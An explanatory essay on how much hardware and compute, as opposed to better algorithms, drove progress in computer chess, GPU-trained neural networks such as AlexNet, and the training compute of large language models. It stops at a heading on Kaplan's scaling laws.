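Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories showed what speed alone could do with his chess machine, Belle. It began as an ordinary program that examined about 200 positions a second. He then moved more and more of the work into special circuits, and by 1981 Belle examined about 160,000 a second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. At that speed, searching 3 million positions takes about 19 seconds, while searching 2.3 trillion would take more than five months.

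Ken Thompson also had Belle play against itself, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. Monty Newborn's history of computer chess dates these experiments to the late 1970s, while Arsenault and Heinz (1999) have 1982. The results convert into Elo points, the usual chess rating. If a player scores a fraction s of the available points, the difference in rating is

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

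The four-ply copy took 16 of 20 points from the three-ply copy, which gives a rating difference of 241 points. The five-ply copy took 14.5 of 20 from the four-ply copy, which gives a difference of 168. With only 20 games in each match, chance could easily have moved either figure by 100 rating points.

In a second experiment, versions of Belle searching from four to nine plies deep all played one another. Such results led to a rule of thumb that each extra ply added about 250 rating points and each doubling of speed about 100. The two figures agree if each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, which is about two and a half doublings. But the gains per ply shrank once Belle's rating passed about 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player. Two copies of one program also have the same weaknesses, so the copy that searches deeper may win more often than it would against other opponents.

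In a 2005 interview, Ken Thompson recalled estimating that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be good enough to compete for the world title.

### Deep Blue and Deep Fritz

IBM's Deep Blue tested that estimate. Its predecessors copied Belle's circuit layout onto single chips. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists speeds for this line of machines from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, a doubling every year. Ordinary processors, improving 52% a year, became about 150 times as fast over those 12 years. Deep Blue's line became 4,000 times as fast, so custom chips, and using more of them at once, contributed a further factor of about 26.

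The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 chess chips attached to an IBM computer with 30 ordinary processors, though Moravec gives 256 chips and 32 processors. Programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess. He rated it at only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. Without the chess chips, the IBM computer would have examined about 60,000 positions a second.

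Deep Blue looked 14 plies ahead on average. World champion Garry Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996 and lost to the improved one 3½–2½ in May 1997. The machine had doubled its speed between the matches, which by Belle's rule is worth at most 100 rating points. IBM's team had also worked with grandmasters to improve how the machine scored positions. Six games are far too few to tell how much each change helped.

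In late 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4–2 without losing a game. It ran on a PC with two Intel processors and examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. One of its two wins came when Kramnik overlooked an immediate checkmate, so the score somewhat overstates the program's strength. Even so, if playing strength depended only on speed, Deep Fritz would have been hundreds of rating points weaker than Deep Blue.

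Deep Fritz made up the difference by searching more selectively. By then most PC programs used null-move pruning, in which the program searches a position as if one side had skipped its turn. If that side still stands well, its best real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the program stops searching that line. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, estimated that searching one ply deeper took three times the work, compared with 5.5 times for Belle.

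A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If each ply multiplies the work by b, a program that examines N positions per move reaches a depth of about ln N / ln b. Assume three minutes per move:

- Deep Blue examines 36 billion positions. With b = 5.5, that gives 14 plies.
- Deep Fritz examines 1.4 billion. With b = 5.5 it would reach 12 plies, but with b = 3 it reaches 19.

Deep Blue actually searched to a depth of 17 or 18 plies. The formula's close match is partly luck, because real programs search some lines much deeper than others, and the same formula overstates Belle's depth by about two plies.

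Better software made each gain in speed more valuable by lowering the effective branching factor, b. A processor ten times faster adds about 1.4 plies of search depth when b is 5.5 and 2.1 plies when b is 3. The benefit of speed also depends on how a program scores positions. Hans Berliner removed most of the chess knowledge from his program HiTech and found that the gains from extra speed followed a very different curve in the stripped-down version, LoTech.

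Deep Fritz also depended on its hardware. A good 1999 PC could run even Stockfish 8, a much later program, at only about 127,000 positions a second. Special chips had let IBM reach the champion's level about a decade before mass-produced processors made that possible.

### Old programs on new computers, and the reverse

One way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to hold one fixed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes how the Swedish Chess Computer Association has long rated programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. A more direct method is to run a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one.

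Paul Christiano explains in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* why these two tests can give different answers. A new program might beat an old one with 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's power to match the new one. Programmers tune their work for the machines they have, so some of what looks like better software is adaptation to better hardware. An old program may use a fast modern computer badly, and a new one may include methods that help only at high speed.

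*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports a test of the first kind, which Hippke published in 2020. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the designer of Belle.) Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, to match the processors of earlier years. It reached Kasparov's level at about 68 MIPS, the speed of an ordinary Intel 486 PC of 1994, so beating him with 2016 software would not have required a supercomputer.

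| Computer speed (MIPS) | Stockfish 8's rating | Gain from the last doubling of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 2219 | 309 |
| 68 | 2831 | 160 |
| 546 | 3125 | 74 |
| 4,369 | 3260 | 35 |
| 139,814 | 3407 | 32 |

The test simulated slow machines only by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and it allowed a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had. Stockfish's developers chose its settings by playing millions of test games on volunteers' computers. Programmers in 1994 lacked the machines to run such tests, so they could not have written Stockfish 8 through ingenuity alone.

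*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a follow-up, reverses the experiment. An old program gained only 274 points from 200 times as much compute, or 36 points per doubling. Because returns diminish, hardware accounts for about half of the total improvement over ten years but only about 22% over 25 years.

Katja Grace reached a similar figure by a different method in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She collected performance records for logic problems, board games, factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and the data, though noisy, were consistent with hardware providing about half of that gain. Across the six fields, gains from better algorithms were roughly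 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. People had produced some of the records to show off better software, which probably inflates software's share of the gains.

The split between hardware and algorithms was comparable for logic problems, where it has been tested directly. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

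### Compute and performance in five fields

Thompson and colleagues gave compute more credit, but they measured something else. For chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, they collected records of how well successive systems performed and how much compute each one used. They then fitted a straight line,

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so b is the gain from ten times as much compute. The share of variation in the table is the statistic R², which measures how closely the points follow the line.

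| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go, since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil wells (BP) | 43 percentage points more successes | 85% | 33 |

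The evidence varies a lot in quality. The weather series comes from the American weather service, whose error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found usable compute figures in only five. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were scarce or suspicious.

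The oil estimate also cannot hold over a long period. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth would raise the success rate by 228 points. Thompson and colleagues offset this with a decline of 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. A small error in either trend would therefore greatly change the other.

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concludes that steady improvement takes exponentially growing compute. For chess and Go, this depends partly on how skill is measured, because Elo points are logarithmic. A tenfold increase in compute brings a gain of 242 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so the returns look much less discouraging when measured in odds.

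Chess software improved over the same decades as hardware, so a close fit does not show that compute caused the improvement. A line fitted to compute alone also captures the gains from better software. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for compute implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use it. The fitted line would put Deep Blue about 340 points above Deep Fritz because it does not account for nine years of better software.

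A stricter test in an appendix to the paper compares changes in performance between observations with changes in compute, which removes the trend they share. The gain from ten times the compute falls from 242 to 93 points in chess and from 43 to 22 percentage points in oil, but only from 246 to 209 points in Go. For weather, the effect remains statistically significant for three-day forecasts but not for those four to seven days ahead. The test may miss delayed gains, since programmers may need years to exploit a new machine, and the chess result has a very large margin of error.

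Compute's share of the rise in chess ratings depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to add. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year while compute grew 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. If a tenfold increase adds 242 points, compute accounts for about 90% of the rise. The share falls to about 75% with the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 points, and to 35% with the appendix's figure of 93 points.

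Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on engineers' experiments. For example, before asking for a computer twice as fast, the weather service can let a forecast that must normally finish in one hour run for two hours and see whether it improves. They add that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines if the extra compute had not helped. Both arguments are convincing evidence that compute helps, but neither measures how much of the progress it caused. Forecasters also gained satellites and better observations over the same period.

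Their one controlled experiment on protein folding found a much smaller gain from compute alone than the trend across different programs. The Rosetta@home project ran the same software with more and more compute. According to the fitted coefficients, ten times the compute added 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, depending on the difficulty of the protein. (The text says 3% to 8%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The trend across different programs was 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, roughly ten times as much, but it included the change from older methods to DeepMind's AlphaFold neural networks.

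## The end of rising clock speeds and the move to graphics chips, 2004 to 2012

Chess programs and most other software ran faster on each new processor until about 2004, when clock speeds almost stopped rising. Chipmakers responded by putting several cores, each a complete processor, on one chip. Extra cores help only programs that can divide their work among them, and few AI methods can do this as well as neural networks. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips, often tens of times as fast as on ordinary processors. One of them, AlexNet, won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that most computer vision researchers soon adopted the method.

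### Leakage and heat

Dennard's rules require engineers to lower a chip's voltages in step with the size of its transistors. These include the supply voltage, which drives the circuits, and the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor switches on. If the threshold does not fall along with the supply voltage, the transistor becomes slow. But the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Figures in Horowitz, Alon and colleagues' *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) imply a tenfold rise for every 80-millivolt drop. That rate depends on temperature rather than transistor size, so making the transistor smaller does not help.

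For a circuit running at 1 volt in the 90-nanometre technology of 2004, Horowitz and colleagues calculated an ideal threshold of 182 millivolts. They also cite a result by Nose and Sakurai that a well-balanced design uses about 30% as much power for leakage as for switching. Suppose engineers had shrunk such a chip by another 30% under Dennard's rules:

1. The threshold falls by 30%, or 55 millivolts, so each transistor leaks about 4.8 times as much.
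2. The chip holds twice as many transistors and runs at 0.7 times the voltage. Leakage power rises by a factor of 2 × 4.8 × 0.7 = 6.7.
3. Switching power stays the same, so leakage goes from 30% of it to about 200%.
4. Total power rises from 1.3 to 3.0 times the switching power, more than double.

Engineers could instead leave the voltages alone. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to C × V², so it would fall by only 30%, the same as the capacitance, rather than by about 65% as under Dennard's rules. Twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often would use 2 × 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.96 times as much power. Even at an unchanged clock speed, they would use 1.4 times as much.

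Chips had little room for more heat by then. Clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation, although transistors became only about 1.4 times as fast. According to Horowitz and colleagues, this had increased power per unit of area 30-fold. In May 2004 Intel admitted that it had hit a "thermal wall", the Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reported. The company cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its latest Pentium 4, and brought forward its dual-core chips by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*.

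Two cores at half speed use less power than one at full speed, because a slower circuit needs less energy for each operation. Small cores can also provide more total speed from the same number of transistors. In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Borkar and Chien (2011) cite a rule of thumb that a core's speed grows only with the square root of its number of transistors. They estimate that 150 million transistors could make six large cores with a combined speed of 6, or 30 small ones with a combined speed of 13. The small cores reach 13 only if the program can keep all 30 busy. If 10% of a program has to run in sequence, adding cores can't make it more than ten times as fast.

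In the sixth edition of their textbook, Hennessy and Patterson date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. They show growth in processor speed falling from 52% a year to 23% after 2003, then to 12%, and then to 3.5%, a doubling every 20 years. *Impact of Technology on Computer Architecture* (Alameldeen and Shriraman, 2021) places the drop to 12% in 2011. Growth of 23% a year made the processors of 2011 about five times as fast as those of 2003, when growth at the old rate would have made them 28 times as fast.

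The slowdown also gave specialised chips more time to earn back their cost, because a given lead over ordinary processors lasts about twice as long if those processors improve by 23% a year instead of 52%. Borkar and Chien write that software developers had seen little reason to adapt programs to special hardware that ordinary processors might soon overtake, but that this had changed by 2011.

### How a neural network learns

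A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result becomes an input to the next layer. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel. The last layer has ten units, one for each digit, and the unit with the highest output gives the network's answer.

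The weights start as random numbers. During training, the program runs an image through the network and compares the output with the correct answer. It then uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how a slight change in each weight would change the error. The program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with other images, usually millions of times.

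Take a unit with weights 1 and 3 that receives the inputs 4 and 2. Its sum is 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. Suppose the correct output is 9:

1. The squared error is (10 − 9)² = 1.
2. The slope of the error for each weight is 2 × (10 − 9) × input, which gives 8 for the first weight and 4 for the second.
3. The program subtracts a small fraction of each slope, here one hundredth. The weights become 0.92 and 2.96.
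4. The new sum is 0.92 × 4 + 2.96 × 2 = 9.6, which is closer to 9.

Real layers have many units, and programs usually process images in batches. The next table adds a second unit and a second image, with two numbers for each image.

| | Image 1: (4, 2) | Image 2: (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A: weights (1, 3) | 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 |
| Unit B: weights (2, −1) | 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −3 |

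This is a matrix multiplication. None of the four sums depends on another, so four processors could compute them at the same time. One of AlexNet's layers has 4,096 units with 4,096 inputs each, and its programmers used batches of 128 images. That makes 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 independent sums, each of 4,096 products. Working backwards through the layer takes matrix multiplications of a similar size.

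Some of the work still has to happen in order, because each layer needs the results of the layer before it and each change to the weights starts from the previous one. This makes it hard to speed up training by dividing the images among separate computers. Most of the gain has to come from splitting up the arithmetic within each step, which requires many processors that can exchange data quickly.

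### Why graphics chips suited the work

Graphics chips contain many small cores because drawing an image repeats the same few calculations for a huge number of points. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes the Nvidia GTX 280, a desktop graphics card with 240 cores in 30 groups of eight. Each group has 16 kilobytes of fast memory, and all the groups share a gigabyte of slower memory on the card.

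To multiply two matrices on a graphics chip, the programmer divides the sums into blocks. A group of cores takes a block, copies the numbers it needs into its fast memory, and calculates many sums at once. If the data for one block have not arrived, the group works on another. An ordinary core uses many of its transistors for caches and for controlling the order of instructions, while a graphics chip uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. The graphics chip loses much of this advantage if its cores have to follow different instructions or fetch data from scattered addresses.

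Moving data between the computer and the graphics card can take longer than the arithmetic. Raina and colleagues needed about 20 milliseconds to multiply two matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, and most of that time went to transfers. They reduced the transfers by keeping the network's weights on the card throughout training and sending the training examples in large batches.

The video game market had already paid for the design of these chips, so the remaining obstacle was programming them. Until 2007, programmers had to express any calculation as a series of drawing operations, and the few groups that trained neural networks this way got only modest speed-ups. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its graphics chips in a language similar to C.

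### From weeks to a day

Raina and colleagues at Stanford University worked with deep belief networks, a kind of neural network that learns patterns from unlabelled examples. They compared a GTX 280 graphics card with a 3.16 GHz dual-core processor, which used a well-optimised library for matrix arithmetic. The times are for one million training examples.

| Weights in the network | Dual-core processor | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
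|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

They attribute the larger speed-ups to the graphics chip's greater efficiency on big matrices. But in their measurements, the graphics chip's time per weight fell by only about 15% between the second and third networks, while the ordinary processor's rose 3.6-fold. The larger speed-up on the third network therefore seems to come mostly from the ordinary processor slowing down, and better software for large matrices on that processor might have closed much of the gap. On two other kinds of model, the speed-up was only 5 to 15 times.

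Even so, Raina and colleagues could train a four-layer network with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks. Comparable networks in earlier papers had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights. The experiment measured only speed, not whether the bigger networks would be better at recognising things.

### An old method sets a record

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained ordinary layered networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They deliberately used plain backpropagation instead of recent methods. Before each pass through the training images, their program slightly rotated, stretched and distorted every digit, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

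The GTX 280 ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and took 115 hours to train, compared with about six months on an ordinary processor. The network misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous best methods, which were more complicated, had error rates of 0.39% and 0.40%.

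Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". The record is weak evidence for this, since a difference of four or five digits could easily be chance. A better comparison is with a plain network from 2003, which had one hidden layer of 800 units and an error of 0.70%. Much larger networks, trained for longer, halved that error, which is hard to explain by luck. Their smallest network, with 1.3 million weights, had an error of 0.49%. More layers did not always help, as a network with nine hidden layers had an error of 0.44%, worse than the best one.

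MNIST was also an easy test by then. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), Cireşan and colleagues reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several networks. However, few computer vision researchers thought that results on small grey images of digits would carry over to photographs.

### AlexNet

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton University began without neural networks in mind. Li met a lot of scepticism, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Online workers labelled the pictures, and the collection grew to about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. From 2010 an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images. Programs were usually judged by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right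 label was not among a program's five best guesses.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry. AlexNet has 60 million weights in eight layers. Five of the layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same weights to small patches at every position in the image. The first layer uses 96 sets of 363 weights for the whole image.

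Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of its units on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. A variant with half as many units in each convolutional layer fitted on one card, but its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points higher.

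The team also used several newer techniques:

- Units that replace negative sums with zero learned several times as fast as the S-shaped functions that were standard before.
- Dropout switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely too much on another. It reduced overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images instead of learning general patterns, but roughly doubled the number of steps needed.
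- A method of balancing the activity of neighbouring units cut top-5 error by 1.2 points, and overlapping the patches that the network summarises cut it by another 0.3.

### Hardware, data or technique

Backpropagation became popular in the 1980s, and convolutional networks trained with it date from 1989. In a prologue they added later, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that deep networks needed both "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

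Even with 1.2 million labelled images, AlexNet overfitted unless its developers also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies. Without those copies, they would have had to make the network much smaller. With only tens of thousands of photographs, which was typical a few years earlier, two graphics cards would probably not have been enough. Once the developers had ImageNet, the main limits on the network's size were the cards' memory and the time they were willing to wait.

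The techniques are harder to separate from hardware, because some of them saved computing time. A unit that learns several times as fast can save as much time as a processor that runs several times as fast. The team separately measured accuracy improvements of 1.2 and 0.3 points, which are small compared with the 10.9-point lead over the second-best entry. However, the paper gives no final error for a version without dropout or with the older units, so those two techniques could account for much more of the lead.

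Experiments that change one factor at a time could separate the effects of data, hardware and technique. Cireşan and colleagues came close to this for hardware by running an old method on new chips with an old set of images. A test for photographs would require training a large network with 1980s techniques on all of ImageNet, with as much compute as it could use, and then training AlexNet on only a few tens of thousands of images. If the first network nearly matched the original AlexNet and the second did badly, data and hardware would explain most of AlexNet's success. If the first failed however long it trained, technique would explain more. Later methods matched AlexNet with far less compute, so better algorithms could have replaced some of the hardware.

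Ordinary processors would have taken about nine years to become 40 times as fast if they improved by 52% a year, and 18 years at 23% a year. The graphics chip therefore gave a researcher with one desktop computer at least a nine-year head start. Big companies could already train large networks without graphics chips. In 2012 Google trained a network to recognise cats, among other things, on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Within a year another group had done the same job with a handful of graphics cards. Graphics chips made large networks affordable for a university laboratory.

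There is therefore good evidence that more compute was necessary and that graphics chips were the cheapest source of it, but not that compute would have been enough without ImageNet. CUDA appeared in 2007 and the ImageNet contest began in 2010, too close together to separate their effects by date.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses this history to argue that an idea can win the "hardware lottery", meaning it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that loses can look like a failure for decades. Hooker's earliest example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837. He never finished it, partly because he could not make the parts precisely enough, and engineers rediscovered many of his ideas a century later.

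Her main example is the neural network, which relies on large matrix multiplications. An ordinary processor handles these poorly because it fetches data from memory through a single channel. Researchers were calling for highly parallel hardware in the early 1980s, but most of the parallel machines built that decade ran logic or Lisp programs. The hardware that eventually worked was developed for video games and happened to suit neural networks.

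Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned Lisp or the logic programming language Prolog, both of which suited programs that apply rules to symbols. Neural network researchers had to write much more of their own software, often in C++. Hooker argues that this helped rule-based AI stay popular for so long.

Lisp machines make that last example less convincing. Rule-based AI had purpose-built computers, a convenient language and, in Japan, a large government project, yet expert systems still disappointed their buyers. Good hardware was not enough, which is consistent with Hooker's view that an idea can fail for lack of any one of the many things it needs. But this makes her theory hard to test, because any failure can be explained by bad hardware or, if the hardware was good, by something else that was missing.

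She also understates what ordinary processors could do. She writes that it simply was not possible to train networks with multiple layers on them, but by 1989 researchers had trained small multilayer networks to read digits. Cireşan and colleagues claim only that big networks of this kind were almost impossible to train on ordinary processors, and their six-month estimate supports that claim.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers have more control than the word "lottery" suggests, because they can influence what chipmakers build by writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which creates a market for it. This is more realistic for a method with paying users than for an untested one. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the lottery also has a benefit, because hardware that favours one approach concentrates effort on it, as happened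 after AlexNet.

A deeper disagreement is about what makes one idea better than another. If better means more accurate for the same number of operations, hardware can make a worse idea win by making its operations cheaper to run. If it means more accurate for the same money, then an idea is better partly because it runs well on cheap chips, and neural networks were the better idea in 2012 but perhaps not in 1990. Hooker's argument depends on the first meaning, while a laboratory deciding how to spend its budget will care more about the second.

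Hooker worries mainly that chips designed for today's neural networks may make other approaches more expensive to try in the future. She cites capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that keeps better track of how the parts of an object fit together. Barham and Isard found in 2019 that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. This shows that unusual designs run more slowly on such chips, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded on hardware that suited them, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model. A direct test would require designing a chip for capsule networks, which she estimates would take two to three years and cost tens of millions of dollars, with no customers waiting to buy it.

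## Training compute and scaling laws since 2012

In 2012 AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics cards. Eight years later, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as much computation to train. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since then. Most of this growth came from companies spending more, and only a small part came from cheaper chips. Companies were encouraged to spend more by experiments showing that language models improve at a predictable rate as they get bigger and train on more text.

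### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Many developers do not publish it, so researchers estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran.

For a language model, the first method needs only two numbers: N, the number of parameters (mostly weights), and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations roughly as follows:

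1. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N.
2. Backpropagation takes about twice as many, or 4N, because it calculates slopes both for the weights and for the inputs to each layer.
3. Each token therefore takes 6N operations, and the whole training run takes C ≈ 6ND.

The rule leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which is small unless the passages are very long. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) checks the rule against a fuller count for six models. The fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher than the rule's estimate.

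Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23, operations. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 1.5 million seconds, or 17 days.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40% sustains the 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the example. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) usually assumed 33% for graphics chips. For AlexNet, two cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, running for five and a half days at 33% utilisation, give 5.0 × 10^17 operations.

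Counting AlexNet's operations directly gives almost the same answer. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, which makes 4.9 × 10^17 operations including backpropagation. The two methods seldom agree this closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. The 6ND rule would have given less than a tenth of this total, because it counts only six operations per image for each of AlexNet's 60 million weights, and the convolutional layers reuse their weights across each image.

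### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, with little visible change during the field's booms and busts.

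The 3.4-month doubling time did not hold up as a long-term rate. OpenAI based it on only 15 systems, ending with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and used most of its compute to simulate games. GPT-3, nearly three years later, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. An outlier like this makes growth look very fast up to that point and very slow afterward.

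*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides 123 systems into three groups. Up to 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law. It then grew much faster as neural networks spread. Starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies trained a third group of models that used about 100 times as much compute as the rest. Sevilla and colleagues chose the models in this third group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards, so the line between the two recent groups is uncertain.

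| Source | Systems | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All, 1952–2010 | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| OpenAI | Largest, 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary, 2010–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale, 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Largest language models since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

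The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI had replaced its groups with a simpler rule that counted any model among the ten largest when it came out. Excluding the AlphaGo programs, growth in these models' training compute slowed to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so they could grow quickly until they needed dedicated clusters.

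Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations and that training its successor, GPT-4, which came out less than three years later, took 2 × 10^25. That is growth of about 4.5 times a year.

### Chips, time and money

Epoch AI also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run rose 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Because these factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The number of chips accounts for about 40%, training time for about a third and chip speed for 27%.

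Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google trained one network on 800 graphics chips in 2016, and that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 in 2024.

Chip speed overstates hardware's contribution for a given budget because faster chips also cost more, so price-performance is a better measure. By one estimate, the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 2^(1/2.5) = 1.32 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is ln 1.32 ÷ ln 5 = 0.17, or about a sixth, of a fivefold annual growth in training compute. Over five years at this rate, training compute grows 3,125-fold, and better price-performance supplies a factor of four. Developers must make up the remaining factor of about 780 mostly by paying for more chips and using them for longer.

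Epoch AI's more recent estimate that price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023 raises the hardware share to about a quarter. Its estimate that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year is consistent with this, since it leaves a factor of 1.43 a year for everything other than spending. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips, so the three-year average rate may not continue.

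Longer training runs account for a third of the growth in training compute, but runs cannot keep getting longer forever. A run that takes too long ends up using outdated chips and methods, and Epoch AI estimates that the sensible maximum is about nine months. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that length around 2027. Developers would then need to buy chips even faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

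### The transformer

Most of the growth in training compute since 2018 went into transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, the network scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and mixes in information from those with high scores. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", the token "it" should draw mostly on "ball". A second kind of layer then processes each token separately, and the network repeats the pair of layers many times.

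Before the transformer, language models were usually recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which process one token at a time and keep a running summary of the earlier tokens. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 sequential steps. When a transformer is trained, the whole passage is available from the start, so graphics chips can process every token in a layer at once using large matrix multiplications. A transformer still has to generate new text one token at a time.

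The original transformer was cheap. OpenAI's estimate of its training compute is about 15 times AlexNet's, or roughly a forty-thousandth of GPT-3's.

### Kaplan's scaling laws

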